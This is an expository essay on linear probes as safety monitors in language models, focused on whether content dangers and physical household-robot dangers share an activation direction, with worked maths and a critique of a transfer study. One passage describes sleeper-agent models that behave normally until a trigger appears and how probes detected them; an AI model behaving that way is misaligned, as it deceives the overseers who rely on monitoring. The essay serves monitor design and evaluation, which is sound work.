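# Testing whether language models represent different kinds of danger along the same direction

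## How probes and transfer tests work

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a language model's internal activations, which are the numbers the model computes while processing a text. Researchers first used probes to find out what grammatical information these activations contain. In AI safety, probes also serve as monitors because they can flag a harmful request before the model starts to answer. *Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026) describes this kind of detection as a practical component of the guardrails around deployed models.

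A request for a poison recipe is a content danger, because it asks for something dangerous and its wording shows this. An instruction to a household robot to heat soup in a metal bowl in the microwave is a physical danger, because it does damage only when the robot carries it out, and nothing in its wording is alarming. A model might represent both kinds of danger along one shared direction, in which case a probe trained on poison requests could also flag the microwave instruction. Researchers usually check this with a transfer test, in which they train a probe on one category of danger and apply it, unchanged, to another. The result matters to people who build monitors, because a probe has some chance of catching dangers missing from its training data if the direction is shared, but each kind of danger needs its own training examples if the directions are separate.

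Unfortunately a transfer score does not settle the matter by itself, because several quite different situations can produce the same score.

### Activations, layers and directions

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, that is, a list of numbers. This vector then passes through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write the work of one layer of a transformer (the design behind most current language models) as two additions:

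h′ = h + attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention step brings in information from other tokens. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, transforms each token's vector separately. Each layer only adds to the vector, so it acts as a running total, called the residual stream. An activation, or hidden state, is the value of that vector for one token after one layer. It has thousands of components, 8,192 in Llama-3.3-70B, the main model in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026).

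Anyone who trains a probe must therefore choose a layer and a token. Sim and Park use the activations at the last token of the prompt after every layer. Attention at that token can draw on everything before it. Ying and colleagues study false statements in the model's answers and train on the average activation over the answer's tokens. Neither choice is more correct in general, but a direction found at one layer and token may not exist at another.

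Most probing rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. To measure how strongly the concept is present in an activation, one takes the dot product of the two vectors, multiplying them component by component and adding up the products. The result grows as the activation extends further along the direction. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all concepts are best represented this way, from a weak version, in which only some are. The weak version has good support, since linear probes succeed on many models and concepts. The evidence against the strong version is that some representations spread over several interacting subspaces or depend on nonlinear transformations. They treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which seems right here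 because two dangers could share something that no single direction captures.

### From labelled examples to a direction

The simplest probe needs only two averages. Let m₁ be the average activation of the unsafe examples and m₀ the average activation of the safe ones. The mean-difference direction is

d = m₁ − m₀

and the score of a new activation h is the dot product d · h. The probe flags h as unsafe if the score exceeds a threshold, for instance the score of the point halfway between the two averages.

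Logistic regression, the other common method, turns a weighted sum into a probability:

p(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + c)))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant c until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. The probe is still linear, because flagging everything with a probability above one half is the same as flagging everything for which w · h exceeds −c.

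Logistic regression and the mean difference can give different directions from the same data. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, explain this with a hypothetical model that represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another, not quite at right angles to the first. Logistic regression tilts its weights away from the truth direction to cancel interference from the unrelated feature. The mean difference still points along the truth direction, as long as the feature varies independently of truth.

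Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, give the exact form of this tilt. Let S be the covariance matrix of the activations within a class, which records how widely they spread along each component and how the components vary together. The direction that best separates the classes, known as the Fisher discriminant, is then

w = S⁻¹ d

up to a scale factor. If both classes follow normal distributions with the same S, no other score separates them better, and logistic regression arrives at the same direction given enough data. With fewer examples than dimensions and classes that a plane can separate perfectly, a lightly penalised logistic probe drifts instead toward the direction that leaves the widest gap between the classes. That is a common situation when activations have thousands of components. So the weights of a probe reflect the concept, but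 also everything else that varied in the training set and how many examples it contained.

To compare two directions u and v, researchers compute the angle θ between them:

cos θ = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here ‖u‖ is the length of u. An angle of 0 degrees means the vectors point in the same direction, 180 degrees means they point in opposite directions, and 90 degrees means they have no linear relation. In high-dimensional spaces, nearly all pairs of random directions are almost perpendicular. With 4,096 dimensions, the cosine of a random pair is typically about 1/64 in magnitude, so the angle is within about a degree of 90.

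### The transfer table

When researchers test several categories of danger, they put the results in a table, with a row for each category a probe was trained on and a column for each category it was tested on. The diagonal cells show performance on fresh examples of the training category. The other cells show out-of-distribution (OOD) performance, meaning performance on a source or category that was absent from training. An off-diagonal score is hard to interpret without the diagonal scores in the same row and column. For example, a score of 0.75 on danger B may be a large drop from the 0.99 the probe scores on its own category, or it may be as high as a probe trained on B itself would score.

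The number in the cell is usually the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random unsafe example scores higher than a random safe one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A value well below 0.5 means that the probe separates the examples but ranks them backwards. This should happen, for example, in LLaMA-2-13B, where Marks and Tegmark found that true and false sentences of the form "x is larger than y" separate along one direction, and sentences of the form "x is smaller than y" separate along the opposite direction. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, the two sets separate along a common direction.

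A working monitor needs a threshold, but AUROC is calculated without choosing one. The useful measures for a monitor are the detection rate (the share of unsafe examples above the threshold) and the false-positive rate (FPR, the share of safe examples above it). Two probes with similar AUROCs can have very different detection rates. Sim and Park's probe, which combines evidence from all layers, had an average AUROC of 0.955 across nine models on examples from its training benchmarks, compared with 0.941 for the best single-layer probe. When each probe's threshold was set to give an FPR of 3%, the gap in detection rate was 7.9 percentage points.

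### A worked example

Suppose that safe activations follow a normal distribution with mean zero and a variance of one in every direction. Activations for dangers A and B have the same spread, but their means are at distances 4 and 3 from the origin, respectively. The angle between the two means is 49 degrees. Each probe uses the mean-difference direction for its training danger, scaled to length one. Its threshold is halfway to that danger's mean, so the threshold is 2 for the A probe and 1.5 for the B probe.

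Examples of B have an average score of 3 × cos 49°, or 1.97, along A's direction. This is just under the threshold of 2, so the A probe detects 49% of them. The AUROC is the probability that a random B example scores higher than a random safe one. The B score minus the safe score has a mean of 1.97 and a standard deviation of √2, since each score has a variance of one. The AUROC is therefore Φ(1.97/√2) = 0.92, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

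The reverse test applies the B probe to examples of A. Their average score along B's direction is 4 × cos 49°, or 2.62, which is above the threshold of 1.5. The probe detects 87% of them, with an AUROC of 0.97.

| Probe trained on | Safe wrongly flagged | A detected | B detected | AUROC on A | AUROC on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 98% | 49% | 0.998 | 0.92 |
| B | 7% | 87% | 93% | 0.97 | 0.98 |

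The angle between the A and B probes is the same in both directions, but the A probe detects only half of the B examples, while the B probe detects 87% of the A examples. Part of this gap comes from the thresholds. With the B probe's threshold raised to 2, each probe wrongly flags 2% of safe examples, and the B probe's detection of A falls to 73%. The rest of the gap arises because A lies further from the safe examples, which makes it easier to detect at any given angle. The gap therefore doesn't show that B is the more general danger and A a special case of it.

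Now suppose the angle is 76 degrees. The A probe's AUROC on B drops to 0.70, and it detects only 10% of B. This poor transfer doesn't establish that the model represents the two dangers separately, because one direction can still detect both. A probe along the direction midway between the two means, 38 degrees from each, reaches an AUROC of about 0.99 on A and 0.95 on B. Even at 90 degrees, where each danger's own probe is at chance on the other, the midway probe reaches 0.98 on A and 0.93 on B.

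A single direction can detect both dangers even though nothing in this set-up gives the model a general notion of danger. The direction only has to point partly toward each of them, and the one midway between the two means does so unless the means point in nearly opposite directions. A single probe that works on every kind of danger is therefore weaker evidence of a general notion than it may seem. Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their kinds of falsehood together and took its success as confirmation that general truth directions exist, despite poor transfer between some pairs. That conclusion holds if a general direction is simply one that detects every kind, but it doesn't show that the model represents what the kinds have in common. Ying and colleagues themselves allow that such a direction may be a blend of several specific ones. For the same reason, "shared direction" here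 means only a direction along which the model represents what two dangers have in common.

### When the spread is uneven

Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, and this changes which angle between directions matters. Ying and colleagues estimate that fewer than 100 effective dimensions, out of 8,192, carry most of the variation in their data.

Let the safe examples have mean zero, let A and B have means a and b, and let all three classes share the covariance matrix S. A probe with weights w gives the examples of B an average score of w · b, and the scores within each class have a standard deviation of √(wᵀSw). (The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row, so that wᵀSw is a single number.) What counts for transfer is the average measured in standard deviations:

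separation = wᵀb / √(wᵀSw)

and the AUROC is Φ(separation/√2), as before. The best probe for A has weights S⁻¹a. Putting these into the formula gives

separation = √(bᵀS⁻¹b) × C

C = aᵀS⁻¹b / (√(aᵀS⁻¹a) √(bᵀS⁻¹b))

The square root in front of C is the separation that B's own best probe would achieve, and C is the fraction of that separation that the transferred probe achieves. C has the form of a cosine between the two means, except that the inverse of S weights every product. In the worked example S was the identity matrix, so C was the ordinary cosine of the 49-degree angle between the means.

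The same quantity can be written with the probe weights u = S⁻¹a and v = S⁻¹b in place of the means:

C = uᵀSv / (√(uᵀSu) √(vᵀSv))

The weighting matrix is now S itself. Ying and colleagues call this form Mahalanobis cosine similarity, but they use the covariance of the whole test set instead of the within-class covariance used in the derivation. The section on lying and deception describes their test of it on real probes.

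The plain cosine between probe weights can be very misleading, even in two dimensions. Suppose the variance is 16 along the first axis and 1 along the second, with a = (16, 1) and b = (16, −1). The best probes have weights (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular, so someone who looked only at the angle between them would conclude that the model represents the two dangers along unrelated directions. But C is 15/17, or 0.88, and the A probe reaches an AUROC of 0.995 on B. The plain cosine between the means a and b is 0.99, which overstates the similarity.

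In the example, using A's plain mean difference as the probe, without the correction for covariance, raises the separation on B from 3.64 to 3.98. This can happen because S⁻¹a is optimal for A but not necessarily for B. Sim and Park saw something similar on real data. Optimised linear boundaries were sharper on the mixture of benchmarks that supplied the training examples, but readouts built from class means kept their separation more reliably on the hardest held-out benchmarks. A transfer table made with logistic probes alone may therefore understate how much two dangers share.

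### Earlier doubts about probes

Linguists and computer scientists met many of these problems before anyone applied probes to danger. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, describes how early studies took a high score to mean that a network's representations contained a property in usable form, and a low score to mean that the property was missing. Belinkov found both conclusions hasty. A classifier can extract a good deal of information even from the activations of a randomly initialised network, so raw accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline. The dataset is also an imperfect proxy for the property being tested. And a successful probe shows that activations correlate with labels, but not whether the network uses the information.

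A probe could also score well by learning the task itself, even if the model didn't represent the property being tested. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave each word a random part of speech, the same one wherever the word occurred, and trained the probes again. A probe can learn this control task only by memorising which label goes with each word. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between the real score and the control score selectivity. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The second probe's high score on the real task is much weaker evidence about the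 model, because the probe scored nearly as well by memorising random labels. This is much of the reason safety researchers keep to linear probes.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies control tasks to probes that predict whether patching, which means copying an activation from one run of a model into another, will succeed. Success depends on how early in a chain of reasoning the activation occurs, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. The real probes beat this control by 0.284 in AUROC on average in one model and by 0.263 in another, so they must have detected more than position.

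Random labels don't reveal whether a probe for danger relies on an incidental cue. If every unsafe prompt in a dataset happens to contain the word "illegal", a probe that responds to that word alone will do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, so it will be rated highly selective. Shuffling within groups that share the suspected cue, as in the patching study, catches the problem, but only if researchers suspect the right cue. Testing on another category of danger is a broader check, since a cue peculiar to one dataset will often be absent from another.

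### Why a probe may fail to transfer

A probe trained on one kind of danger may fail to transfer to another for at least five reasons. The model may represent the two kinds along separate directions, the threshold may have shifted, the probe may have relied on particular words, the layer or token may be wrong, or there may be too few examples. Only the first would be a finding about how the model represents danger in general.

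A shifted threshold is the easiest to recognise. Suppose the prompts in B's dataset, both safe and unsafe, are longer than those in A's, and the extra length moves every activation one unit up along A's direction. In the worked example, the A probe would then detect 83% of B instead of 49%, and it would wrongly flag 16% of the safe prompts from B's dataset instead of 2%. A shift of one unit down would lower both rates and make the probe look nearly useless. Neither shift changes the AUROC of 0.92, provided that the safe examples in the comparison also come from B's dataset. If they come from A's, the shift changes the AUROC too, because the probe's score then reflects a difference in prompt length as well as in danger. A good AUROC with a poor detection rate is therefore a reason to set a new threshold, and is not evidence against a shared direction.

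A lexical shortcut is a word or phrasing that predicts the label in the training data but isn't the concept under study. A probe that relies on one falls toward chance accuracy when the test category lacks the cue, and can fall below chance when the cue goes with the opposite label. Marks and Tegmark discuss a related but subtler problem. In sentences that place a city in a country, true statements pair names that belong together, like Beijing and China. When "not" is added, the statements that pair those names become false. A probe that had learned close association instead of truth would do well on the plain sentences and get the negated ones backwards. Their remedy was to train on both sets together, so that association no longer predicts whether a statement is true.

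Probes at different layers can correctly give different answers about how two directions are related. Marks and Tegmark found that the directions separating true from false in the plain and the negated city sentences are opposite in early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, roughly perpendicular further up, and aligned in later layers. The result can also depend on which token the activations come from. At the full stop ending the sentence, activations varied most with whether the sentence was true. At the last word, they sometimes varied most with the word itself, so that all sentences ending in "China" clustered together, whether true or false. Before concluding that two dangers have separate directions, one would want to see the result across many layers and at more than one token position.

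Too few examples can make a probe's direction very inaccurate. In a 4,096-dimensional version of the worked example, suppose A's mean difference is estimated from 100 safe and 100 unsafe examples. Each average has a small error in every dimension, and these errors add up to a squared length of about 82, compared with 16 for the true difference. Two such estimates from separate samples would be about 81 degrees apart. With 5,000 examples in each class, the angle falls to 25 degrees. The small sample also lowers the A probe's AUROC on B from 0.92 to about 0.71, and on A itself from 0.998 to about 0.87. A low score on the diagonal of the table is therefore a warning sign that the sample is too small. The effect is weaker in real activations because their variation is concentrated in far fewer dimensions. It is stronger for more complicated probes because, as *On the data requirements of probing*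 (2022) points out, larger classifiers need more training data.

Because of this noise, a measured angle should be compared with a random-split null rather than with 90 degrees. To build the null, researchers divide the examples at random instead of by category, compute the angle between the two resulting directions, and repeat this many times. The angle between the real categories is evidence that they differ only if it lies outside the range of these random angles. The next section applies this check to real data.

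Even when none of these faults applies, a negative result does not prove that a property is absent. Barez and colleagues list inferring absence from low accuracy as an inappropriate use of probing. Ying and colleagues make a similar point about transfer, noting that a general direction may exist even if training on one category did not find it.

### Why a probe may transfer

A successful transfer has two possible explanations that are hard to tell apart. The model may represent a concept that both dangers share, or the two datasets may share a confound, some other property that separates unsafe from safe examples in both.

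The geometry cannot show what a shared component represents. In the worked example, the means are 49 degrees apart, which fits a model in which both dangers share a component of length 2.8 and each has a further part of its own. The shared component might represent harmfulness, but it might equally represent an imperative tone, or the fact that people wrote the unsafe prompts and a language model generated the safe ones. Every number in the transfer table would be the same in each case. To tell harmfulness from a confound, researchers have to change the data. They can match safe and unsafe examples for length, source and phrasing, or build a test set in which the danger and the suspected confound occur separately.

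If researchers compare two categories of danger with the same set of safe examples, any error in the safe average enters both mean differences and makes them look more alike. For example, if two dangers each lie at distance 4 from the safe average in perpendicular directions, again in 4,096 dimensions, then with 100 unsafe examples for each and 100 shared safe examples, the measured angle would be about 65 degrees instead of 90. Using separate safe examples for each danger removes this bias.

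A probe can also score high because the two groups' activations lie very far apart. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on sleeper agents, which are models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt, such as a statement that the year is 2024. The researchers computed a mean-difference direction from generic pairs of text, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered yes or no. This direction separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.99, even though the examples used to compute it contained no triggers. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggested that the trigger changes the activations so strongly that many directions separate the two groups, which would explain the result without the model having a sense of its own dangerousness. The direction may still be good enough for a monitor, but the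 result is weak evidence of a shared concept. Testing directions computed from unrelated questions would show how well they separate the same groups.

Intervening in the model yields evidence of another kind. In ablation, researchers remove an activation's component along a direction w and let the model continue from the altered activation:

h′ = h − ((h · w) / ‖w‖²) w

In steering, researchers instead add a multiple of the direction, h′ = h + αw, where α sets the strength. If ablation or steering changes how the model treats both dangers, the direction has some influence on the model's behaviour and isn't merely correlated with the labels. Finding no change doesn't rule out such an influence, because the model may hold the same information in several places, so that ablating one direction has no effect. A change after steering isn't conclusive either, since steering may disturb other features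 and alter the behaviour through them.

The direction that best detects a concept is usually not the one that steers best. Sadeghi and Becker compared a range of directions between the covariance-corrected probe and the mean difference, for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing was. A failed attempt to steer with the weights of a logistic probe is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores the concept, and is worth repeating with the mean difference.

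## Dangerous words and dangerous physical actions

The most direct comparison of content danger and physical danger is *When Words Are Safe but Actions Kill* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which studies household robots that use a language model as a planner to break instructions into steps. Its example of a content danger is "ignite the curtain", and its example of a physical danger is "microwave an egg", since the egg may explode. Wang and colleagues concluded that language models represent the two along separable directions, and that a monitor therefore needs training on both.

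The paper came out in July 2026, and a revision in August renamed content danger "textual jailbreak" and physical danger "physical jailbreak". The original names are clearer, because a jailbreak usually means a prompt written to get around a model's safety training, and someone who asks a robot to microwave an egg isn't trying to do that.

### Six hundred household tasks

The tasks come from *SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark set in simulated household rooms. GPT-4 wrote 300 hazardous tasks from a list of the objects in a room, the actions the robot can take and a category of harm. It then wrote 300 safe tasks, using the hazardous ones as references. Tasks in both groups average about five steps. Yin and colleagues tested nine designs for robot planners, and the most cautious refused only 10% of the hazardous tasks, which is a good reason to want a separate monitor.

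Wang and colleagues divided the hazardous tasks by searching them for 25 keywords. They labeled the 113 tasks that matched as content dangers and the other 187 as physical dangers. "Break" occurs in 34 of the content dangers and "drop" in 29.

This division is narrower than the one between a poison recipe and a metal bowl in the microwave, because all 300 hazardous tasks ask a robot to do something physical in a house. Igniting a curtain and microwaving an egg both do physical damage. Yin and colleagues describe the risks in all 300 tasks as explicit. *Refusals That Bend* (2026), a study of when robot planners refuse, makes a similar point about the benchmark with the example "Place the bread on the stove and turn it on". The wording is mild, but a reader can recognize the danger without seeing the kitchen. The two groups differ in vocabulary, but how much they also differ in kind of danger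 depends on how well the 25 words track that difference.

### Two directions 76 degrees apart

Wang and colleagues recorded the activation at the last token of each instruction. For each kind of danger, they computed the mean-difference direction between the safe tasks and the tasks with that danger, and trained a logistic probe to separate the two. They tested four sizes of Qwen2.5, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and two models from other developers, Phi-3.5-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B. In each model they used one layer, between just over half and three quarters of the way through.

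| Model | Angle between mean differences | Angle between probe weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.1° | 75.9° |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.6° | 74.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 63.2° | 71.6° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 67.7° | 71.9° |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 32.9° | 77.3° |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 58.9° | 71.1° |

The models that keep the dangers furthest apart differ between the two columns. Phi-3.5-mini has by far the smallest angle between mean differences and the largest between probe weights. Within the Qwen family, the first angle grows with model size while the second shrinks slightly. Wang and colleagues treat the mean-difference angle as the conservative summary and don't interpret the probe-weight angle without a baseline.

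Their baseline is a random-split null, which they computed for Qwen2.5-3B. They divided the 300 hazardous tasks at random into groups of 113 and 187, trained a probe on each group against the same 300 safe tasks, and measured the angle between the two sets of weights. They repeated this 200 times. The random angles averaged 60.35 degrees with a standard deviation of 1.58, and none reached the 76.33 degrees that they measured for the real division in this test. The real angle lies about ten standard deviations above the random average. (The reported p-value, below 0.0001, must assume a normal distribution, since 200 repetitions alone can't support a value much below 0.005. At ten standard deviations this hardly matters.)

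Two random groups from one set of tasks give directions 60 degrees apart because of the shortage of examples described earlier. A probe for Qwen2.5-3B has 2,048 weights and only 413 or 487 tasks to fit them to, so its direction depends partly on accidental features of those tasks. Suppose each probe's weight vector is the sum of a part common to both probes and an accidental part of the same length, with the accidental parts perpendicular to each other and to the common part. The dot product of the two vectors is then the squared length of the common part, which is half of each vector's squared length, so the cosine is 1/2 and the angle is 60 degrees.

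In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) measured the same effect for sentiment. They collected pairs of pleased and annoyed messages, divided the topics into two halves of about 30 pairs each, and computed a direction from each half. In English, using the last token, the mean differences from the two halves had an average cosine between 0.74 and 0.87 depending on the model, or angles of 43 to 30 degrees. The weights of logistic probes agreed less than the mean differences in all 23 combinations of model, language and method that they could compare. In one English comparison, the cosine was 0.516 (59 degrees) for probe weights and 0.858 (31 degrees) for mean differences. Probes could still predict sentiment when the directions agreed poorly. In Yoruba, one model's mean differences were 84 degrees apart, but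 a probe at the same layer had 62.5% accuracy, where chance is 50%.

The noise that separates random groups by 60 degrees also widens the angle between the real ones. A rough correction divides the observed cosine by the one that random groups produce:

cos 76.3° / cos 60.4° = 0.236 / 0.495 = 0.48

This is the cosine of about 61 degrees, so the two underlying directions may be about that far apart, even though the probes are 76 degrees apart. The corrected angle is close to the random average only by coincidence. Two random groups share one underlying direction, so the same correction would reduce their angle to zero. The correction assumes that the accidental parts are as large for the real groups as for the random ones and are otherwise unrelated. Said and colleagues use a reference value based on the same relation and warn that its assumptions may not hold for activations.

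More data would reduce the need for such corrections. *From Stories to Features* (2026) estimated directions for 1,036 concepts and measured the noise by computing each direction twice, from separate halves of the data with 500 stories for each end of the concept. In all three models studied, every concept's distance from its nearest neighbour was at least 2.4 times what the estimated noise could account for. Where data are scarce, researchers can at least measure how stable a direction is. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) had only 64 examples per moral category and 2,049 probe parameters. It resampled the examples 200 times, retrained the probe each time, and called a direction stable only if its average cosine with the original exceeded 0.8.

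### What the random split can't rule out

The random-split null is good evidence that the angle isn't just noise. But it only tests whether the division into content and physical danger is related to the activations, and a division made by keyword is bound to be, because activations reflect the words in the prompt. If only one group contains "break" and "drop", the probes will differ even if the model represents the danger in both groups identically.

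Any systematic division by vocabulary might widen the angle in this way. If someone divided the hazardous tasks by whether they mention an appliance, the two probes would probably be more than 60 degrees apart, but nobody would conclude that the model has a separate notion of appliance danger. A better null would use many such divisions, each based on a different set of words and producing groups of 113 and 187. The angle for the original keywords would be interesting if it were unusually large compared with those.

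The evidence is even weaker for the other five models, because Wang and colleagues didn't complete null tests for the larger Qwen models and report none for Phi-3.5-mini or SmolLM2. The random angle depends on the number of dimensions and on how the activations vary, so the 60 degrees from Qwen2.5-3B can't serve as a baseline for the other models. All six models have probe-weight angles between 70 and 80 degrees. This similarity might reflect a common way of representing danger, but it might also come from using the same 600 tasks, keywords and fitting method for every model.

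Wang and colleagues also removed the content direction from the physical one to check that the two weren't duplicates, and detection fell by less than 1.5 percentage points. This is weak evidence that the directions are distinct. They are 76 degrees apart, so the physical direction kept 97% of its length after the removal, and a small drop was likely whatever the directions represent.

### How much an angle says about transfer

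Even a reliably measured angle wouldn't show how well a probe transfers. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) found that probes kept working even when the directions had moved a good deal between models. He kept the danger the same and changed the model, the reverse of the usual transfer test. He trained probes on four base models, which have learned only to continue text, and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One was the developer's chat model. The other was a distilled model, made by further training the base model on reasoning written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1.

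The probes were trained on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, both containing alarming words. The safe prompts include "How can I kill a Python process?" and the unsafe ones include "How can I kill a person?" Tsatsos compared the mean-difference directions of each base model and its successors. Distillation had rotated them by 31 to 35 degrees, and chat training by 17 to 34 degrees. The AUROC of the transferred probes, which started between 0.88 and 0.93, still rose by at most 0.027 and fell by at most 0.011. On a second set of prompts not used in training, the changes ranged from a loss of 0.015 to a gain of 0.053.

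The geometry predicts some of this. If the safe and unsafe activations formed two equally round clouds, a rotation of 35 degrees would reduce a probe's separation by 18%, which is a small loss in AUROC when the separation is large. On the distilled models, the probes kept 88 to 98% of the separation that a newly trained probe achieved, more than the 82 to 86% predicted from the angles alone. A probe's score depends only on the component of the activation along its weights, so any part of the rotation at right angles to the weights leaves the score unchanged. Tsatsos calls this pattern exploratory because it rests on four model families.

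He also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". Distillation rotated these by similar amounts, so a rotation of about 30 degrees isn't specific to the safety direction. The keyword division lacks this kind of control, which compares the category of interest with other systematic categories as well as with chance.

Tsatsos's result doesn't mean that content and physical danger share a direction. His mean-difference directions were at most 35 degrees apart, whereas those in the Qwen models are 49 to 68 degrees apart. If the clouds were round, an angle of 68 degrees would reduce the separation by 62%. The angles between his probe weights were again larger than those between his mean differences, at 39 to 48 degrees between each base model and its distilled successor. He points out that two regularised probes can differ even when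 the directions behind them agree, so in practice it is better to measure transfer directly.

### Transfer in the two directions

Wang and colleagues did measure it, with a transfer test each way. The table gives detection rates for the Qwen models.

| Model | Content probe on content | Content probe on physical | Physical probe on physical | Physical probe on content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89.4% | 19.8% | 76.5% | 68.1% |
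| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.5% | 31.6% | 76.6% | 76.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.8% | 32.6% | 77.1% | 72.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 91.2% | 31.6% | 80.8% | 85.0% |

The content probes detect only 20 to 33% of physical danger in the Qwen models, 38% in Phi-3.5-mini and 26% in SmolLM2. The physical probes detect much more of the content danger, with 68 to 85% in the Qwen models, 67% in Phi-3.5-mini and 72% in SmolLM2. Wang and colleagues call this reverse transfer incomplete and count it as further support for two separate signals.

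The diagonal scores suggest instead that the models represent the two dangers along related directions. In Qwen2.5-7B the physical probe detects content danger as often as it detects new examples of physical danger, and in Qwen2.5-32B it detects content danger more often. The probe therefore transfers well, although a probe trained on content danger does better. If the directions were unrelated, the physical probe should have had little success with content danger.

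The keywords also affect the two tests differently. Every hazardous task that contains a keyword is in the content group, so none of the physical tasks contains one. A content probe that relied on words like "break" would therefore lose that cue on the physical tasks, which would produce a low detection rate. The physical probe can't have used the keywords as signs of danger, because its unsafe training tasks contained none of them. If anything, it would have learned to treat "drop" as a sign of safety, since the word occurs in 12 of the safe tasks. The probe's success on content danger must rest on something else that hazardous tasks have in common. That could be harm, or it could be other vocabulary, since GPT-4 wrote the hazardous and safe tasks separately and from different instructions.

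### The missing false alarms

These detection rates have another problem. Wang and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 0.0% for every one-danger probe in the table, but in the same models, a combined probe trained on both dangers wrongly flags 11.7 to 13.7% of the safe tasks.

If the physical probe in Qwen2.5-32B really flags no safe tasks, it makes 53 errors in 600 tasks, missing 36 physical and 17 content dangers. The combined probe makes 74 errors. On the same assumption, the physical probe also makes fewer errors than the combined probe in the other three Qwen models, though by smaller margins, with 80 against 83 in Qwen2.5-3B. It would be strange for a probe trained without any content dangers to be more accurate overall than one trained on both kinds.

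The 0.0% was probably measured on the safe tasks used in training. A probe with thousands of weights can fit a few hundred training examples perfectly, so it would flag none of those tasks, however often it flagged new ones. Wang and colleagues don't state which safe tasks they used for the figure.

The 19.8% detection rate in Qwen2.5-3B is hard to interpret without a trustworthy false-positive rate or an AUROC. The table shows the AUROC that each detection rate would imply at several possible false-positive rates on new safe tasks, assuming that the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, as in the earlier AUROC formulas.

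| False-positive rate on new safe tasks | Content probe on physical (19.8% detected) | Physical probe on content (68.1% detected) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| 5% | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| 13.7% | 0.57 | 0.87 |

If the content probe wrongly flags 1% of new safe tasks, it ranks physical dangers above safe tasks fairly well and mostly needs a lower threshold. If it wrongly flags 13.7%, as the combined probe does, it is barely better than chance. The physical probe transfers well in every row.

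Tsatsos's data contain a clear case of the first kind. He set each probe's threshold to detect 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, then used the same threshold on toxic prompts from another benchmark. The probes detected only 19 to 34% of these, close to the range for Wang and colleagues' content probes. Yet they separated the toxic prompts from ordinary instructions with an AUROC of at least 0.94.

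The content probes are also likely to have a strict threshold, because they were trained on 113 dangers and 300 safe tasks, while the physical probes were trained on 187 dangers and the same safe tasks. Logistic regression is affected by the proportion of each class, and the settings that Wang and colleagues list for their probes don't correct for this. A content probe therefore needs stronger evidence to flag a task as dangerous, which lowers its detection of physical danger for reasons unrelated to direction.

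A simpler classifier in the same experiments flags a task if its activation is closer to the average content-danger activation than to the average safe activation. In Qwen2.5-3B, this classifier detects 46.5% of physical dangers and wrongly flags 16.3% of safe tasks. Under the same normal assumption, these rates imply an AUROC of about 0.74, and the implied values for the larger Qwen models lie between 0.71 and 0.78. The content tasks therefore carry a moderate amount of information about physical danger, more than the low detection rates of the logistic probes suggest. The averages also transfer better than fitted weights here, as Sim and Park found on harmful requests.

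### What a combined probe adds, and what words alone can do

Wang and colleagues recommend the combined probe as the monitor. It is trained on safe tasks and both kinds of danger together, and across the Qwen models it has an accuracy of 86.2 to 87.7% and an AUROC between 0.926 and 0.950. It detects at least 93.8% of content dangers and 79.1 to 82.4% of physical ones. These results are useful in practice, but they don't help decide whether the two dangers have shared or separate directions, because one direction can detect both dangers in either case, as in the worked example.

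Wang and colleagues also plotted the tasks by their positions along the content and physical directions in Qwen2.5-3B. A threshold along the content direction misclassified 163 of the 600 tasks, and one along the physical direction misclassified 159. A boundary that used both positions misclassified 148, only 11 fewer than the physical direction alone, which suggests that the two directions carry similar information about danger. The combined probe on the full activation makes only 83 errors, so much of the information it uses lies outside both directions.

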